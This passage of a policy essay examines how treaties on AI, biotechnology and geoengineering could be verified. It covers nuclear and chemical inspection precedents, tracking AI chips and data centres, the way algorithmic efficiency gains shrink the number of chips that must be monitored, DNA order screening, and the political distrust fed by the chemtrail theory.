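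Bannon's opposition to international agreements is slightly less sweeping. At a conservative conference in 2017, he praised Trump for leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, because this "let our sovereignty come back to ourselves". In the same answer he looked forward to new trade deals with one country at a time, so his objection, at least on that occasion, was to large multilateral agreements. An AI agreement between the United States and China would avoid that objection, but Bannon is also one of the fiercest critics of the Chinese Communist Party and has attacked sales of Nvidia's chips to China. He would probably demand intrusive checks on Chinese sites and might resist the same checks on American ones.

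Other signatories are much more comfortable with international authority. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks and called for international agreements (Xinhua). Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel and the dialogue. Admiral Mike Mullen testified in favor of the New START treaty in 2010, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under that treaty, Russian inspectors visited American bases.

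The coalition could therefore break up as soon as someone proposed an enforcer, much as the large majority for world federation broke up after 1948. Reciprocal inspections like those under New START seem most likely to hold it together, because each government sends its own inspectors and no third party gains authority over either. This is an inference from what the signatories have said about trade, arms control and the UN. To confirm it, Bannon and Beck would have to say whether they would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre in return for access to a Chinese one.

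## What treaties on AI, biotechnology and geoengineering would have to monitor

People who fear that treaties lead to surveillance often imagine something like the system Bostrom described, in which cameras and microphones follow everyone. No existing inspectorate resembles it. A treaty on a new technology might require such a system if enough people could misuse the technology at home and inspectors had no easier way to find them. Whether those conditions hold is a factual question, with different answers for AI, biotechnology and geoengineering.

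### How nuclear and chemical inspections work

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. They measure the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the IAEA can also ask for a special inspection when it thinks a state has told it too little. The IAEA (2025) reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. These are places such as reactors, fuel plants and research centres, so hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry meets an inspector.

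Inspectors' powers have grown over time. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared as nuclear facilities, often at a day's notice. Sceptics can fairly point to this expansion, though each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021. After military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025), and it had no power to force Iran to readmit them.

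The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects plants that declare certain chemicals. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Both treaties allow "managed access", under which the inspected state may cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers, as long as inspectors can still check what they came for.

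The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, further limits inspections in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), if the owner of a declared plant refuses to let inspectors in, American officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They have to show that the OPCW chose the plant by neutral rules, but not that anyone there has broken the law. If the owner of an undeclared site refuses, they may need a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a violation. If they don't have enough evidence, the inspection doesn't take place, but the United States has still complied, because the treaty lets governments take account of their constitutional obligations. Most plants would have at most two routine inspections a year, and inspectors should avoid financial, personnel and research data as far as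 possible.

A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw powerful arguments that the Supreme Court would strike down warrantless inspections of this kind. Congress largely met this objection by providing for warrants in the law that implements the treaty. The law also makes it illegal to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection.

These protections leave a gap, because inspectors would have no grounds for a criminal warrant to search a laboratory hidden well enough to leave no evidence. Nobody knows how much this matters, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The gap could be wider for AI. The Justice Department relied partly on chemical plants already being heavily regulated, which means their owners can expect less privacy. American data centres are not regulated in the same way, so Congress would probably need to require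 large ones to register before inspectors could count on administrative warrants.

### Looking for chips

Software is easy to copy and hide, so proposals for AI treaties focus on the specialised chips used to train and run the most capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven would keep a register of where the chips are, and seven would send inspectors to data centres.

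New chips are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms make the memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore argues that tracking chips from the factory onwards would work better than searching for undeclared data centres later.

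Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. How easily inspectors could find a hidden data centre depends on its size, measured here in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

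| Chips | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that usually appears in public reports |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant that is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very little, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

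Satellites reliably find data centres of 10,000 chips or more, unless the owner is deliberately hiding them. A treaty that covered only sites of that size would require monitoring a limited number of industrial buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. There are certainly more now, but the number is still on the scale at which the IAEA works.

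Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. States would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The treaty would ban training any system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Anyone using more than 10^22, about what 16 H100s can do in a week, would have to hand over their code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

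Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even this draft would affect very few private individuals. But it would affect many universities and small companies, which might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The John Birch Society would probably condemn a rule that an American university needs a Chinese official's signature before it can train a model.

Companies and governments also worry that inspectors will steal secrets, so engineers are working on ways to check what a data centre is doing without seeing its models or data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that carries information in or out. The devices would compute hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters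 it. An inspector could later pick some of these hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check it for violations while keeping it private. The design does not require either country to trust the other's processors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a simpler clue, the electric current that a chip draws. The researchers tested it on recordings in which they had hidden periods of training inside ordinary use of a model.

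These methods could replace much of the human inspection, but so far they have only been designed or tested in laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips until the methods are ready. If neither side trusted the checks, the only option left would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off.

### When the same capability needs fewer chips

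The most serious objection is that the number of sites to monitor will not stay small, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today. At that rate, it will need 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years. The last column below shows how long this would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring under the draft treaty, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

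| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After about two and a half years, the computing power needed to train the capability would fall below the level at which the draft bans training. Within about three years, a patient group could reach the capability with chips that nobody monitors. These dates depend heavily on the rate of progress, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The requirement would fall to the level in the three-year row in nearly five years at the threefold rate, and in about 16 months at the sixtyfold rate.

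Developers can also get a capable system without training one from scratch. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they can train a small model to imitate a larger one, let a model work longer on each answer, or adapt an existing model using less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into it.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to search ordinary buildings for clusters that look like any other equipment. If a gaming computer were eventually enough, they would have to monitor homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". Thiel agrees with them on this point. His remark about monitoring every keystroke exaggerates what a treaty would need today, but it could become fair if algorithms kept improving and governments insisted on total prevention.

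One reply is that the most advanced systems will still need huge facilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so developers have been using efficiency gains to build more powerful systems rather than to cut costs. This reply works if the main danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, but not if a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pandemic virus, is dangerous no matter how many better systems exist. *The Closing Window* adds that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so inspectors need to act before anyone trains it.

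Scher and colleagues would slow the efficiency gains by restricting research on more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This would keep inspectors out of people's homes, but it would mean watching particular scientists because of what they know. Civil libertarians would have good reason to object, and American courts might treat a ban on publishing algorithms as a restriction on free speech. Monitoring scientists would also work badly if AI systems could do the research without human experts.

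Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny because ten or fewer people might control the first superintelligence. That is a serious argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. Readers who doubt either claim would see less benefit in the new powers over researchers.

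A different reply is that a treaty may only have to buy time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. Each country will keep to the pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. As chips improve, a secret project could catch up faster with the most advanced AI systems allowed under the pause. The other side would then have less time to respond, which makes adequate monitoring more expensive. In the paper's main example, the pause can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both countries also do safety research that each can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs also halve.

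The decimal places come from the model's assumptions and don't indicate real precision. Still, a limit of two or three years fits the table above fairly well. Whether that is long enough depends on what people would do with the time. Two years might be enough to secure data centres and agree on testing standards. But Scher and colleagues think even five might be too few to learn how to control superintelligence, and they want a treaty that could last for decades.

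### Screening orders for DNA

A small laboratory can work on a dangerous virus, so biotechnology has no equivalent of the giant data centre. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them, arguing that inspectors would put commercial and military secrets at risk without catching cheats.

Governments have turned instead to the companies that make DNA. Researchers send these companies a genetic sequence online and receive the DNA by post. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies the customer's identity.

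On 5 November 2026 the White House required screening of DNA orders from researchers with federal life-science funding, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. By October 2027 these researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. New desktop DNA printers must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

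The policy therefore monitors the customers of a specialised industry, and most people will never order a gene. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the rules apply only in the United States and leave out machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. Closing these gaps would mean monitoring more people, though mostly those with laboratories.

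DNA screening has attracted support from groups that often disagree. Two bills in Congress that would extend it have backing from both parties. ARI (2026), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, notes that screening appears in the America First Agenda, a conservative programme. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, helped to organise an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and by leaders of American companies that make DNA.

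So American conservatives can accept a DNA screening system that keeps records on scientists and reports some of them to the FBI. It probably helps that no international body is involved and that companies in the industry want their competitors to follow the same rules. But the lack of opposition is weak evidence of what the public thinks, because few people have heard of DNA screening and nobody has yet campaigned against it.

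Screening could also spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the United States requires screening by anyone who sells to Americans, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep those customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive.

### Geoengineering and chemtrails

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It shows how distrust can hinder cooperation before a treaty exists. Governments have not agreed even to study it together. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a UN expert group on it, then withdrew the proposal because countries could not agree.

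The distrust comes partly from the chemtrail theory, which holds that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals that governments are secretly spraying. The trails are mostly ice. In 2016 about one in ten Americans told pollsters that the theory was completely true, and another two or three in ten said it was somewhat true.

Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have since banned geoengineering. Florida's law forbids releasing substances into the air to change the weather, climate, temperature or strength of sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* points out that nobody was doing this in Florida, and attributes the bans to people who confuse geoengineering research with chemtrails. That confusion probably explains much of the support, but people can oppose altering the world's climate without believing in chemtrails, and in 2023 African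 environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use the technology.

Early distrust led legislators in 29 US states to introduce 70 bills restricting geoengineering or weather modification in the 2026 sessions, but only one became law. Alaska is moving from a ban towards permits and close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

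A state's ban on spraying would be compatible with a worldwide ban, but would conflict with a treaty that organised joint experiments. Monitoring geoengineering would be easier than monitoring AI or biotechnology. Cooling the planet noticeably would take a fleet of high-flying aircraft and years of spraying, and satellites can already measure the particles that large volcanic eruptions leave in the upper atmosphere. A few balloons might go undetected, but they would not change the climate. A geoengineering treaty would not need to monitor ordinary people, although those who believe in chemtrails might be the hardest to convince of this.

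### Design features that might reduce distrust

**National enforcement** means that a country's own officials and courts carry out the treaty. This addresses the fear of foreign police, and the provisions on warrants were probably one reason the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a government that wants to cheat controls the officials who are supposed to catch it, so national enforcement is safest in countries with independent courts, which China lacks. For that reason, Scher and colleagues combine it with foreign inspectors.

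Reciprocity gives each side the same access to the other's sites. The US Senate approved New START even though it allowed Russian inspectors onto American bases, which is decent evidence that politicians wary of international bodies can accept reciprocal inspections. But reciprocal access lasts only as long as both governments want it. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

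A **sunset clause** ends a treaty on a fixed date unless its members renew it. Rivals can prepare for that date, for example by stockpiling chips, but this drawback would be small if Gan is right that an AI pause could last only two or three years anyway. Sunset clauses in American surveillance law forced Congress to vote, but most of those votes kept the powers in place. Congress renewed the provision behind the NSA's phone-records programme several times before letting it lapse in 2020, nearly seven years after Snowden's disclosures.

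**Explicit limits on powers** do no harm to a treaty that doesn't need those powers. The no-lockdown clause in the Pandemic Agreement was such a limit, but no leading opponent seems to have changed sides because of it. Limits would do much more harm to an AI treaty. A promise never to monitor clusters below a certain size would reassure owners of small computers, but it could make the treaty useless within a few years as algorithms improved. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency. That makes sense technically, but it is the kind of power that people who distrust international officials expect them to ask for. A compromise would be to require a vote in each country's legislature before any permanent change, though the change might then come too late.

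**Small groups of states** can agree faster and avoid the UN. The draft would start with a council of only the United States and China, each with a veto. The 1963 test ban partly supports this approach, because three governments negotiated it and more than a hundred others later joined. But France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Holdouts would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty, because a single one might build the system that everyone else had given up. Small groups may also be less popular, since the climate and vaccine experiments found that people prefer agreements with more members. Poorer countries, which already resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers, would be living under rules that the United States and China could change without them.
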